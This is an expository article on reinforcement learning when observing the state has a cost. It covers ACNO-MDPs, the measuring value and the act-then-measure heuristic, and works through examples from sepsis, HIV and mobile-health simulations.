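# Costly observation in reinforcement learning and the blind spots of infrequent monitoring

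## What does it mean for an agent to pay for its observations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Standard algorithms assume that the agent sees the state of the world after every action at no cost. But in many real tasks, observations have a cost. Sensors drain batteries, laboratory tests cost money and trouble patients, and people tire of filling in surveys. An agent that has to pay for each observation must learn when to observe as well as what to do, and often the right choice is not to observe.

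The usual example is intensive care. A clinician treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has to choose one treatment after another without being sure how the patient is doing. A blood test would help, but it burdens the patient and the hospital, and a test repeated too soon may show nothing new. Nam, Fleming and Brunskill built a small simulator of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (2021), and we can use its parts to introduce the vocabulary.

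The *state* is everything about the patient that affects what happens next. In the simulator it consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen concentration and glucose level, each with a few coarse values, which makes 720 states. An *action* is a choice of treatment, with antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and ventilation each either on or off. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The reward is 1 if the patient goes home, 0 if the patient dies and 0.25 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards.

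A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, joins these parts to a set of transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the patient moves to state $s'$ after treatment $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. In an MDP, the agent sees the state. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent gets only clues about the state, and it works from a *belief*, which gives a probability for each state the patient may be in, based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. The belief contains all the useful information from that history. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (Reisinger and Tam, 2022) explains that one can treat the belief as the state of a new, fully visible MDP, and that an optimal policy for the new MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

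### The formal model

The clinician's problem lies between full and partial observability, since a test reveals the state but the clinician observes nothing without one. Nam and colleagues named this kind of problem an *action-contingent noiselessly observable* MDP, or ACNO-MDP. "Action-contingent" means that the agent chooses whether to receive an observation, and "noiselessly observable" means that any observation it receives is the exact state.

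Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, give a compact definition. At each step the agent picks a pair $\langle a, m \rangle$. The control action $a$ does something to the world, and the measurement action $m$ is 1 for looking and 0 for not looking. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent then receives the observation

$$o = \begin{cases} s' & \text{if } m = 1 \\ \bot & \text{if } m = 0 \end{cases}$$

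where $\bot$ stands for an empty observation. Looking costs $C(1) = c$, with $c \ge 0$, and not looking costs $C(0) = 0$. The agent tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t, a_t) - C(m_t)\big)\right].$$

In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) used the term *costed return* for the discounted sum of rewards minus the discounted sum of observation costs.

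The subtraction makes sense only if $c$ is in units of reward, so whoever sets up the problem has to decide how much patient welfare one blood test is worth. Nam and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.05. In their simulator, a patient who neither dies nor goes home during the five steps of an episode yields a return of 0.693, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.7. Testing at all five steps at a cost of 0.1 would subtract 0.277, leaving 0.416. At a cost of 0.05, the same care would leave 0.555, even though the patient fares no differently.

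In the model, a test has no effect on the patient, and a treatment has the same effect whether or not a test follows it.

The details vary between papers, and some of the differences matter. In Krale and colleagues' version, the agent chooses whether to measure at the same time as it chooses its control action, and a measurement reveals the resulting state. In Reisinger and Tam's version, the controller first decides whether to pay for an observation and can change its action only if it does, which suits treatments that a doctor adjusts only at an appointment. Bellinger and colleagues allow several kinds of measurement with different costs, as when a doctor can touch and inspect a skin blemish on the spot or send a sample to a laboratory.

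There is disagreement, too, about whether the agent learns its reward on a step when it does not look. Krale and colleagues assume that it does. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that without a measurement nobody can know the reward for the task, and they withhold it. The point is not pedantic, because a visible reward can give the state away. (In the sepsis simulator it gives away little, since every living patient still in hospital brings the same 0.25.)

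### One skipped test, in numbers

Suppose the patient has only two states, stable and deteriorating. Under the current treatment, a stable patient stays stable over one step with probability 0.8, and a deteriorating patient becomes stable with probability 0.3. These figures are invented for illustration. The last test found the patient stable, so the belief puts probability 1 on "stable".

Now the clinician continues the treatment and skips the next test. The new belief comes from the old one and the transition probabilities:

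$$b'(s') = \sum_s b(s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

After one skipped test, the probability of "stable" falls to $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.3 = 0.8$. After a second it is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.70$, and after a third it is 0.65. The probability approaches 0.6, so in this example a very long wait leaves the clinician hardly more uncertain than a moderate one. A test at any point moves the probability to 1 or 0. Whether the test is worth $c$ depends on whether its result could change the treatment, which Krale and colleagues' *measuring value* captures.

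While the tests are skipped, the belief is a forecast made without new information about the patient, so it is only as accurate as the transition probabilities used to compute it.

Engineers call acting without fresh observations *open-loop* control and acting on them *closed-loop* control. The clinician in the example acts open-loop during the *gap*, the time between two successive observations, and closes the loop with each test.

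### Why one payment makes the problem easier

Learning in a general POMDP is hard because the learner never finds out for certain which states it passed through, so it cannot simply count how often treatment $a$ in state $s$ led to state $s'$. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) notes that an agent that can buy a full observation can always remove its uncertainty, while an agent in a general POMDP has no direct way to do so.

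An agent in an ACNO-MDP can learn transition probabilities by counting, because two paid observations in a row record one transition exactly. The counts also apply to unobserved steps, because the treatment works the same way whether or not the agent looks. The agent also does not have to learn how observations relate to states, since it knows from the start that a paid observation is the state and an empty one carries no information. Nam and colleagues used this structure to prove that the number of episodes an agent needs to find a near-optimal policy grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. Earlier guarantees for POMDPs did not cover this case because they require observations to be informative about the state, and an empty observation is the same in every state. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues,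 2025) proves a polynomial bound for a broader class and notes that general POMDPs may need exponentially many samples.

The belief is also simpler, because it depends only on the last observed state and the actions taken since then. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, use this to divide the agent's history into intervals that each start from a known state. At the start of an interval, the agent can commit to a sequence of actions and follow it until the next observation.

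This easier problem is still hard, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the gap between observations. Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein give figures for a robot on a grid of 20 cells in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control*. If the robot may take up to five actions between observations, there are more than 64,000 combinations of the last observed cell and the actions taken since. With up to nine actions, there are more than 16 million.

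An observation tells the agent the state at the moment it looks, but not what happened since the previous observation. Even knowing the current state requires a perfect sensor, which Hansen and colleagues themselves called "a significant limiting assumption". A blood test that sometimes errs, or one that measures glucose but not oxygen, reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

### Skipped, blurred and lost observations

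Observing less often is different from observing less accurately, though the two are easily confused. An agent with a noisy sensor gets a reading at every step, and each reading improves its estimate of the state without making it certain. An agent that skips observations knows exactly what the state was when it last looked, but that information becomes more out of date with each step it skips.

In *Learning to Observe with Reinforcement Learning*, Koseoglu, Kunduracioglu and Özçelikkale (2021) trained agents in both settings. One task was mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gather speed for the other. When agents could choose how accurate each reading would be, they took their most accurate readings near the top of the left-hand slope, where the car must be high enough before it turns round, and their noisiest near the starting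 point. When they could choose only a perfect reading or none, they skipped about half of the readings wherever the car was. Koseoglu and colleagues attributed the difference to the task's lack of randomness, because an agent can calculate the car's current position from one exact reading and its own actions since. This explanation is probably incomplete, since their agent received only the last reading, not the number of steps since then.

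Observations can also go missing without anyone choosing to skip them. *Intermittently Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) deals with controllers that receive state reports over a wireless link, where fading and interference sometimes destroy a report. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) also covers reports that arrive late. In both cases the agent relies on the latest state it has received, as the clinician relies on the last test, and the belief update has the same form. But the agent doesn't choose these gaps and avoids no observation cost when they occur, so training gives it no reason to observe less.

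Ryabchenko and Mou call delays of this kind *exogenous*, and gaps caused by the agent's own actions *endogenous*. Their model allows a mixture of the two. Each action $a$ has a probability $\beta(a)$ of revealing the resulting state. The ACNO-MDP is the special case in which every treatment comes in two copies, one with $\beta = 0$ and one with $\beta = 1$, whose reward includes the observation cost. Values between 0 and 1 describe a sensor that sometimes fails to return a reading.

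One part of a system can also withhold observations while another loses them. In *On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a transmitter sees the state and decides at each step whether to report it to a receiver, which has to control the process without ever seeing the state directly. The channel between them erases some of the reports, so when none arrives, the transmitter may have chosen not to send one or the channel may have erased it.

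### Where the problem comes from

Control theorists studied costly observation before reinforcement learning researchers did. Reisinger and Tam trace the question to Harold Kushner's 1964 paper on the best timing of observations in linear control problems, and to work by Meier, Peschon and Dressler in 1967. Both concern a controller that may take a fixed number of measurements within a limited time. Cooper and Nahi published on stochastic control with an observation cost in 1971, and Anderson and Friedman published papers on "optimal inspections" in 1977 and 1978. Later applications include HIV treatment schedules, river management and mobile phone networks. The literature is scattered across these fields under several names, including "costly observations" and "controllable observations", which may be one reason researchers have come upon the problem more than once.

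Related work studies how to schedule sensors such as radars. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that the action in these problems affects only what the operator observes. Pointing a radar at an aircraft, for example, does not steer the aircraft. An agent in an ACNO-MDP chooses both how to control the environment and whether to observe it. These choices interact, because observing reveals less after a control action with a predictable result.

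Roboticists came to the subject through vision. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) begins its history with Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, and with a 1970 dissertation by J. Martin Tenenbaum, a member of the Shakey team, on a vision system whose computer adjusted its own camera. Ruzena Bajcsy set out active perception as a research programme in 1988. The 2016 paper defines an active perceiver as one that knows why it wishes to sense, and then chooses what to perceive, and how, when and where. The costly-observation problem takes up the question of when to perceive and assigns a cost to observing. Work on active perception mostly treats cost as a general shortage of computing power and sensors.

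Reinforcement learning researchers took up the question in the 1990s. In 1993, Hansen and Cohen's *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty* challenged the practice of sensing at fixed intervals. Their agent chose an action and how many steps to wait before looking again. In their worked example, the waits grew shorter as the process neared a costly state. A year later, Hansen's *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* described a continuum from sensing after every action to never sensing, with the most cost-effective strategy likely to fall somewhere in between.

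Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein then brought this mixture of open-loop and closed-loop control into Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Their grid robot earns 100 if it stops in the upper left cell and nothing if it stops elsewhere. A move costs 4 and goes as intended with probability 0.8, and a look costs 1. From the opposite corner, the optimal plan is to move three times west and once north before looking, although all four moves go as intended only 41 per cent of the time. The robot can wait to look because later moves can make up for an early slip, but it looks before stopping because stopping in the wrong cell would forfeit the 100.

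The current wave of work began in 2020, when Bellinger and colleagues introduced the costed return and *Exploring Optimal Control With Observations at a Cost* (2020) examined how agents cope when they choose not to observe. Bellinger and colleagues came to the problem from active learning, where a program chooses which training examples are worth paying a person to label, and they treated observations of the state as the expensive labels. A year later, Nam and colleagues introduced the name ACNO-MDP and gave the polynomial guarantee. They noted that they had learned of earlier methods for the same set-up, by Bellinger's group and by Zubek and Dietterich, only after their paper was accepted.

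Gao and colleagues have since dropped the assumption that observing leaves the world unchanged. They consider a health app that can ask users how they feel. Asking has no immediate cost, but frequent questions wear users down and make them less responsive to later advice. The agent therefore has to learn the cost of observing from how users behave after being asked, rather than using a number $c$ that a designer fixes in advance.

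## When is one more observation worth its cost?

An observation helps an agent control the world only if it could change a later action. In the earlier example, the patient's probability of being stable had fallen to 0.8 after one skipped test. If stable and deteriorating patients should both stay on the current treatment, a test would not improve the treatment decision, however uncertain the clinician is about the patient's state. But the test may be worth its cost if a deteriorating patient needs a different treatment.

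*Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone flying through a corridor where wind makes its position uncertain. The drone can get its exact position from an external motion-capture system, but each request uses some of its limited bandwidth. A request would waste bandwidth in the middle of a wide corridor, where a small error in position would not change how the drone should steer, but close to a wall the same error could cause a collision.

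### Deriving the measuring value

A measurement reveals the state that results from the control action $a$, so it can improve only the actions the agent takes after $a$.

Let $b$ be the current belief and $b'$ the belief that the agent predicts for the next step if it takes $a$ and does not look. Let $R(b,a)$ be the expected reward for $a$, and let $Q(s',a')$ be the expected return from taking action $a'$ in a known state $s'$ and acting well from then on. An agent that measures will find out $s'$ and can pick the best action for it:

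$$Q(b,\langle a,1\rangle) = R(b,a) - c + \gamma \sum_{s'} b'(s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

An agent that does not measure saves $c$ but has to pick one action for all the states it might be in:

$$Q(b,\langle a,0\rangle) = R(b,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{s'} b'(s')\, Q(s',a').$$

The measuring value, which Krale and colleagues write as MV, is the first quantity minus the second. The reward for $a$ cancels, which leaves

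$$\mathrm{MV}(b,a) = -c + \gamma\Big[\sum_{s'} b'(s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \max_{a'} \sum_{s'} b'(s')\, Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The agent measures if this number is zero or more.

The two terms in the brackets differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Choosing the best action for each state is never worse on average than choosing one action for all of them, so the bracket is never negative. It is zero when a single action is best in every state the agent might be in, and the measuring value is then $-c$. Otherwise, the bracket is the average return the agent would lose by acting on its best guess.

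Krale and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two states that need different actions. Suppose the right action earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, measuring costs $c$, and there is no discounting. If the agent measures, it always takes the right action and gets $1 - c$. Otherwise, it takes the action that suits the more likely state and gets 0.8 on average. The measuring value is the difference, $0.2 - c$, so measuring is worthwhile when $c$ is less than 0.2.

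The 0.2 is the probability of a mistake (0.2) times the loss from it (1). Because both factors matter, uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when to observe. If the wrong treatment lost only 0.1 instead of 1, an observation would be worth at most 0.02 under the same belief. A clinician who is 99 per cent sure that a patient is stable is much less uncertain, but a test is still worth up to 0.1 if missing a deterioration would lose 10 and treating a stable patient needlessly would lose 1.

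If a test's result would matter only several steps from now, the agent should wait, as long as the cost stays the same and measuring is exact and harmless. When its next action will be the same whatever the result, it can take that action first and test one step later. The later test costs no more and reveals a more recent state, so the earlier one is redundant.

Gao and colleagues distinguish between observing to choose a better action now and observing to learn how the world works. The measuring value leaves out the second benefit, so an agent that does not yet know its transition probabilities may have good reason to observe even when the measuring value is negative. The benefit of learning shrinks as the agent's model improves, but observations can keep helping it choose actions indefinitely, because even an agent with a perfect model cannot predict the outcome of a random transition.

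### When a bad result means starting again

Krale and colleagues also consider a version in which the agent can retry after a bad outcome. The agent's first action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise. In the good state, the right action earns 1 and ends the task. An agent that knows it is in the bad state can return to the start, but one that wrongly assumes it is in the good state ends the task with no reward.

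Without measuring, the agent has one attempt and expects to earn $p$. With measuring, it pays $c$ on each attempt until it succeeds. If $V$ is its expected return from the start, then

$$V = -c + p \cdot 1 + (1-p)V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = 1 - \frac{c}{p}.$$

Measuring is better when $1 - c/p$ exceeds $p$, or equivalently when $c$ is below $p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.8$, the threshold for $c$ is 0.16.

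The belief is again 0.8 and 0.2, but the highest measurement cost worth accepting has fallen from 0.2 to 0.16. In the first version, an agent that discovered the bad state could take the right action and collect 1 at once. Here it can only try again, and that attempt needs another measurement. With a success rate of 0.8, the agent takes 1.25 attempts on average. Its measurements together raise the expected reward from 0.8 to 1, so each one is worth $0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16$.

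The two versions differ more when failure is common. With $p = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 0.5 in the first version to 0.25 in the second, because the agent needs two measurements on average. With $p = 0.95$, it falls only from 0.05 to 0.0475. An agent that judges each measurement separately will therefore measure too much, especially in tasks where it often has to start again.

### Choosing the action first

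The exact measuring value is hard to compute because it requires a value for every belief the agent could reach. The equations above assume that the agent will know its state again after its next action, but it may stay uncertain for longer or take another measurement.

Krale and colleagues avoid most of this work with a rule of thumb that they call *act-then-measure*. It has two steps:

1. Choose the control action as if the agent will know the state for certain at the next step.
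2. Given that action, measure if the measuring value is zero or more.

For the first step, the agent needs only the action values of the ordinary MDP, in which observation is free. It averages them over its belief and takes the action with the highest average:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(s,a).$$

This average is an older approximation for POMDPs, known as $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$. It is attractive because the agent can compute one value per state and action in advance and does not have to plan over beliefs.

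The loss from choosing the action this way has a limit. No agent that pays for observations can do better than one that gets them free, so the free-observation return is a ceiling on what any policy can achieve. An act-then-measure agent that measured at every step would take the same control actions as the agent with free observations, and would fall short of the ceiling only by what it paid. If the agent skips measurements only when skipping is better, it does at least that well. So its return is below the best possible by at most

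$$\sum_t \gamma^t c,$$

the cost of measuring at every step. For sepsis tests at 0.1 each, this is the familiar 0.277. For a task without end it is $c/(1-\gamma)$, which can be large even when each measurement is cheap. With $c = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, for instance, the guarantee allows a loss of 1.

Krale and colleagues show that the rule can choose badly. Its first step assumes that the agent will know the next state but ignores the cost of measuring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe action leads to a predictable state worth 0.95. A risky action leads to one of two equally likely states, each worth 1 if the agent then takes the right action and 0 if it does not. With free observation the risky action is better, 1 against 0.95, so act-then-measure chooses it. If a measurement costs 0.3, the agent ends up with 0.7 after measuring which state it is in. The safe action would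 have given it 0.95 without a measurement. The loss of 0.25 is close to the measurement cost of 0.3, so the guarantee could not be much tighter in a case like this.

In the second step, the agent in practice also uses the $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ values to compute the measuring value, and Krale and colleagues warn that this makes it measure too much. In the version with repeated attempts, for example, $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ values a return to the start at 1, because the agent would always succeed eventually if observation were free. This value leaves out the cost of later measurements. The estimated measuring value is then $0.2 - c$, as in the one-off version, so the agent measures at any cost up to 0.2, although measuring is worthwhile only up to 0.16. At a cost of 0.18, it would get 0.775 by measuring and 0.8 by not measuring.

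The same approximation can also lead to too few measurements. For example, suppose a patient has a hidden condition that never changes, and a clinician is 80 per cent sure which condition it is and gets no feedback until treatment ends. If the wrong treatment loses 1 at every step, acting on the best guess loses 0.2 per step on average. A single test that costs 0.3 would save more than its cost within two steps. But the approximation assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so a clinician who uses it compares 0.3 with the loss from only one step and skips the test. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the clinician never tests.

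Gao and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated action values create another bias towards measuring. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and two actions that each have a true value of 0.5 in both. The agent estimates the first action at 0.6 and the second at 0.4 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Picking the action with the higher estimate in each state appears to give 0.6, while always taking the same action appears to give 0.5. A measurement therefore appears to be worth 0.1 when it is worth nothing. Gao and colleagues reduce this bias with double Q-learning, a standard method that uses one set of estimates to pick an action and another to value it.

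### When the model itself is uncertain

*Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* shows that an agent that plans for the worst case may, counterintuitively, observe less often when it is less sure of its transition probabilities.

In one example, the agent lands in either a lucky or an unlucky state. A safe action earns nothing in both, while a risky action brings a large gain in the lucky state and a large loss in the unlucky one. Suppose the gain and the loss are each 10 and a measurement costs 1. If the agent knows that the probability of the unlucky state is between 0.5 and 0.8, it plans for the worst case, 0.8. It then expects a measurement to reveal the lucky state one time in five, which makes the measurement worth 2, so it measures. If the range is 0.5 to 0.95, it plans for 0.95 and the measurement is worth only 0.5, so it takes the safe action without measuring.

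So the agent with the less certain model measures less often, because it assumes the worst, which leaves it with little doubt about what it would find. Krale and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is a real adversary, as in some security problems, but unwanted when the uncertainty only reflects limited data. They keep the cautious control actions but let the agent take extra measurements when these are worthwhile under a less pessimistic model, such as the average one, and the extra cost has a known limit.

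### When measuring does harm

Everything so far assumes that a measurement has a fixed cost and does not change the environment. *Optimizing Algorithms for Mobile Health Interventions with Active Querying Optimization* (Rawashdeh, 2025) tested act-then-measure on a simulated trial of a health app, where both assumptions may fail. The original method performed poorly, and so did a new version that tracks the uncertainty of its value estimates. The new version asked users too many questions because delayed burden, partly hidden rewards and erratic engagement kept its uncertainty high. Rawashdeh notes that the method has no direct way to handle questions that change the user or whose cost comes later.

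Gao and colleagues built a model for such cases, the *actively observable* MDP. At each step the agent sees part of the state and perhaps a free, noisy clue about the rest, then decides whether to measure the hidden part. Unlike the agent in Krale and colleagues' model, it sees the result before it chooses its control action. The larger difference is that the probabilities of the next state depend on both the measurement action and the control action, so any harm from measuring appears in later states and rewards instead of in a charge $c$.

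Let $V_1$ be the best return that the agent can expect from its control action onwards if it has just measured, and $V_0$ the same if it has not. Each depends on what the agent knows about the hidden state, which may be its exact value $u$ or only a belief $b$. The advantage of measuring then splits in two:

$$Q(b,1) - Q(b,0) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{u \sim b}\big[V_1(u) - V_0(u)\big]}_{\text{delayed effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{u \sim b}\big[V_0(u)\big] - V_0(b)}_{\text{immediate effect}}.$$

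The immediate effect is how much better an agent does when it knows the hidden state than when it has only a belief, ignoring any harm from measuring. It is never negative, because an agent that knows the state can choose the best action for it. The bracket in the measuring value is never negative for the same reason. Gao and colleagues cite Jensen's inequality, the general form of this argument. The delayed effect is the difference that disturbing the world by measuring makes to an agent that knows the hidden state either way. It can be negative, and it is zero if measuring changes nothing.

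The delayed effect replaces $-c$ in the measuring value. Suppose knowing a user's mood would improve the app's next decision by 0.2. The app should ask if asking reduces later returns by 0.05, but not if it reduces them by 0.3. Unlike $c$, this reduction may vary with the user's state. Gao and colleagues conclude that measuring may raise the value of the best policy despite the harm.

### The HeartSteps simulations

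Gao and colleagues tested the model on HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity. Each day, the agent decides whether to send a survey asking how committed the user is to being active, and then whether to suggest a walk. The reward is the user's commitment. Both surveys and suggestions lower the user's engagement with the app. Even without a survey, the agent gets a clue about commitment, such as how often the user is active without a prompt.

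The simulator has 42 users, each modelled on one participant in an earlier HeartSteps study. That study did not include the surveys, so Gao and colleagues could not estimate the surveys' harm from its data. They set it by hand at three levels, with average effect sizes of 0, 0.010 and 0.039 relative to the random variation in the reward. They also varied how much a user's current commitment changes the effect of a walking suggestion. This effect size was 0.026 in the version built directly from the data, and they raised it to 0.119 and 0.191 in two others.

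They ran each combination 50 times and compared their agent, which learns when to send a survey, with one that always sends it and one that never does. The table gives the method with the highest total reward in each case.

| How much commitment changes the effect of a suggestion | No harm from surveys | Harm of 0.010 | Harm of 0.039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | Always measure | Never measure | Never measure |
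| 0.119 | Always measure | Learn when to measure | Never measure |
| 0.191 | Always measure | Learn when to measure | Never measure |

When surveys were harmless, always measuring was the right policy from the first day. The learning agent came a close second because it had to discover this. When commitment made little difference to the effect of a suggestion, never measuring was best even if surveys were only slightly harmful. The agent could usually choose well from what it already saw, so a survey seldom changed its decision. In the lower two rows, a user's commitment more often determines whether a suggestion helps or harms, so a survey can reverse the decision. There, with slightly harmful surveys, the learning agent did clearly better than either always or never measuring.

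The results in the right-hand column favour never measuring in a trial of this length, but a longer trial might favour a few well-chosen surveys. The learning agent sent surveys early on and lost reward while it learned what harm they did, which the agent that never measures didn't have to discover. Later in the simulation, the learning agent's total grew faster than the other agent's.

The learning agent's behaviour followed the decomposition. It sent fewer surveys as the harm increased, and more as commitment mattered more to the choice of action. Its estimates of how users' commitment changes were almost as accurate as those of the agent that sent a survey every day, and much more accurate than those of the agent that sent none. A few surveys were enough for learning, so most of the rest were worth sending only if they improved a decision.

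Gao and colleagues also tested Dyna-ATMQ, a learning algorithm based on act-then-measure, which generally earned less. It had to sort continuous quantities such as engagement into four coarse bands, and it could represent the harm only as a fixed cost that the experimenters chose.

How much a survey is worth also depends on what the agent can learn without one. In further runs with a harm of 0.010, Gao and colleagues made the free clue, the user's unprompted activity, uninformative. Where commitment mattered most, the agent that never measures then earned much less than before, because it had relied on that activity for much of the information a survey would have provided.

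## How long should an agent go without looking?

An agent that skips an observation usually learns nothing new until it next observes. Right after an observation, it can therefore work out what it will believe after any number of skipped ones, and when another will first be worth its cost. This lets it decide in advance how long to wait and what to do in the meantime.

### Each look starts a new interval

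Ryabchenko and Mou make this precise for action-triggered observations, where $\beta(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ reveals the resulting state. They write the agent's situation as its last observed state followed by its actions since:

$$x = (s, a_1, \ldots, a_n).$$

The agent only needs to know the last observation and the actions taken since. If two patients were stable at their last test and have had the same treatment since, the same plan suits both, even if one of them was close to death a week earlier.

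The claim depends on two features of the model. First, the chance of an observation depends only on the action, so a missing observation gives the agent no information about the state. (A smoke alarm is different, because its silence is evidence that there is no fire.) Second, the agent sees no rewards during the gap, only their total when the next observation arrives, so it cannot use them to infer the state in the meantime.

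Let $R(x,a)$ be the expected reward for taking action $a$ in situation $x$. Let $(x,a)$ be the same list with $a$ added at the end, and $b_{x,a}(s')$ the probability that the world is then in state $s'$. The best return the agent can expect from $x$ then satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a situation in terms of the situations that may follow it:

$$V(x) = \max_a \Big\{ R(x,a) + \gamma \Big[ \beta(a) \sum_{s'} b_{x,a}(s')\, V(s') + (1-\beta(a))\, V(x,a) \Big] \Big\}.$$

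The square bracket covers two cases. With probability $\beta(a)$, the agent sees the new state $s'$, discards its list and starts again from $s'$. Otherwise it sees nothing and continues with a longer list. Ryabchenko and Mou prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that an optimal policy exists.

When observations have a cost, an agent can plan an endless sequence of actions without ever observing, and for some costs this is the best plan.

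Ryabchenko and Mou also give a learning algorithm and a limit on its *regret*, the total return it loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ features of the state and action. After $K$ episodes, the regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^3 K}{(1-\gamma)^3}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the known rate for problems of this kind in which the agent sees every state.

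Gaps can still reduce return, but this loss does not count as regret because the algorithm is compared with the best policy under the same limits on observation. The algorithm also needs an accurate estimate of how the features change during a gap. An estimate good enough for $K$ episodes may require a number of exploratory samples that grows with $K^2$, and the agent sees the resulting state in each of them. The regret does not include this exploration.

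In two small simulations, Ryabchenko and Mou gave the algorithm the exact features and varied how often observations arrived, from 5 to 50 per cent of steps. The agent could not choose when to look. In RiverSwim, a standard test, the agent has to swim against a current through six states to reach a large reward. The best policy is always to swim the same way, and the agent found it at every observation rate. It learned fastest with the fewest observations, because it committed to one direction for longer and got further upstream. In their new task, RiverBalance, the reward is in the middle and the current pulls the agent away from it. The agent has to correct its position repeatedly, and it earned more when observations were frequent.

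### Counting the time since the last look

The list of actions can become unmanageably long. Reisinger and Tam avoid this by keeping the action fixed between observations, which reduces the list to one action and a count of the steps since the last look. If the agent saw state $s$ and chose action $a$ $n$ steps ago, and $s_n$ is the present, unseen state, the best expected return is

$$v(n,s,a) = \max\Big\{ \mathbb{E}[r(s_n,a)] + \gamma\, v(n+1,s,a),\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} \big(r(s_n,a') + \gamma\, v(1,s_n,a')\big)\big] - c \Big\}.$$

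The first option is to carry on without looking, which raises the count by one. The second is to observe the state at cost $c$, choose the best action for it and restart the count.

The right gap between observations can vary greatly from state to state. In one example, a walker moves one step left or right at a time and earns most at the origin. The agent controls only which direction is more likely. If it sees the walker 30 steps to the right, it should push left. Looking again before 30 steps have passed would be useless, even if it were free, because the walker can't have reached the origin yet. If the agent sees the walker next to the origin, it may need to look again almost at once.

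Their largest application is a model of HIV treatment, adapted from earlier work by Winkelmann and colleagues. A living patient's state is the level of each of four strains of the virus: absent, low, medium or high. Death is a separate state. The strains differ in which of two treatments they resist. Each step is a day, and the aim is to keep the combined cost of illness, treatment and tests low.

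In the model, a test for a stable patient on the correct treatment becomes worthwhile 15 days after the last one, because a sooner test would probably find no change. For an untreated patient in a worse condition, a test is worthwhile immediately and remains so until 53 days after the last one. After that, testing is no longer worthwhile because the patient has probably died.

The second result is odd, since a clinic would normally hear of a death without ordering a test, but it shows why the state should include the elapsed time. The earlier model always started from a fresh result, so it had no policy for a patient whose last test was two months ago. Reisinger and Tam mention long hospital waiting lists as a case where this happens.

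### When ignorance levels off

A simple example shows how never looking can be the best policy. Suppose a hidden switch is on or off, and flips with probability $q$ at each step. The agent cannot move the switch. It earns 1 each time it guesses the switch's position correctly, but does not find out which guesses were right. It may look just before it guesses, but each look reduces its reward by $c$.

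A guess made $n$ steps after a look is correct with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.1$, this is 1 at the time of the look, 0.9 one step later, 0.66 after five steps and 0.55 after ten. It approaches 0.5 but never falls below it, because the agent can always do as well as a coin toss.

For an agent that has no idea where the switch is, a look raises the chance of a correct guess by 0.5 now, by $0.5(1-2q)$ at the next step, and so on. The total discounted gain from one look is

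$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2q)^t = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma(1-2q)}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this is $0.5/0.24$, or about 2.08. An agent that still has some idea of the position gains less from looking, so a look is never worth more than 2.08, however long the agent has waited. If a look costs more than that, the agent should never look again.

Below that limit, the agent should look at regular intervals, since every look leaves it equally well informed. The best gap can be found by comparing the returns for different intervals:

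| Cost of a look | Best gap, in steps |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 |
| More than 2.08 | Never look |

The gap between observations lengthens slowly at first, then without limit as the cost approaches 2.08. An agent looks every 20 steps at a cost of 2 but never looks at a cost of 2.1, even though the two problems are almost the same.

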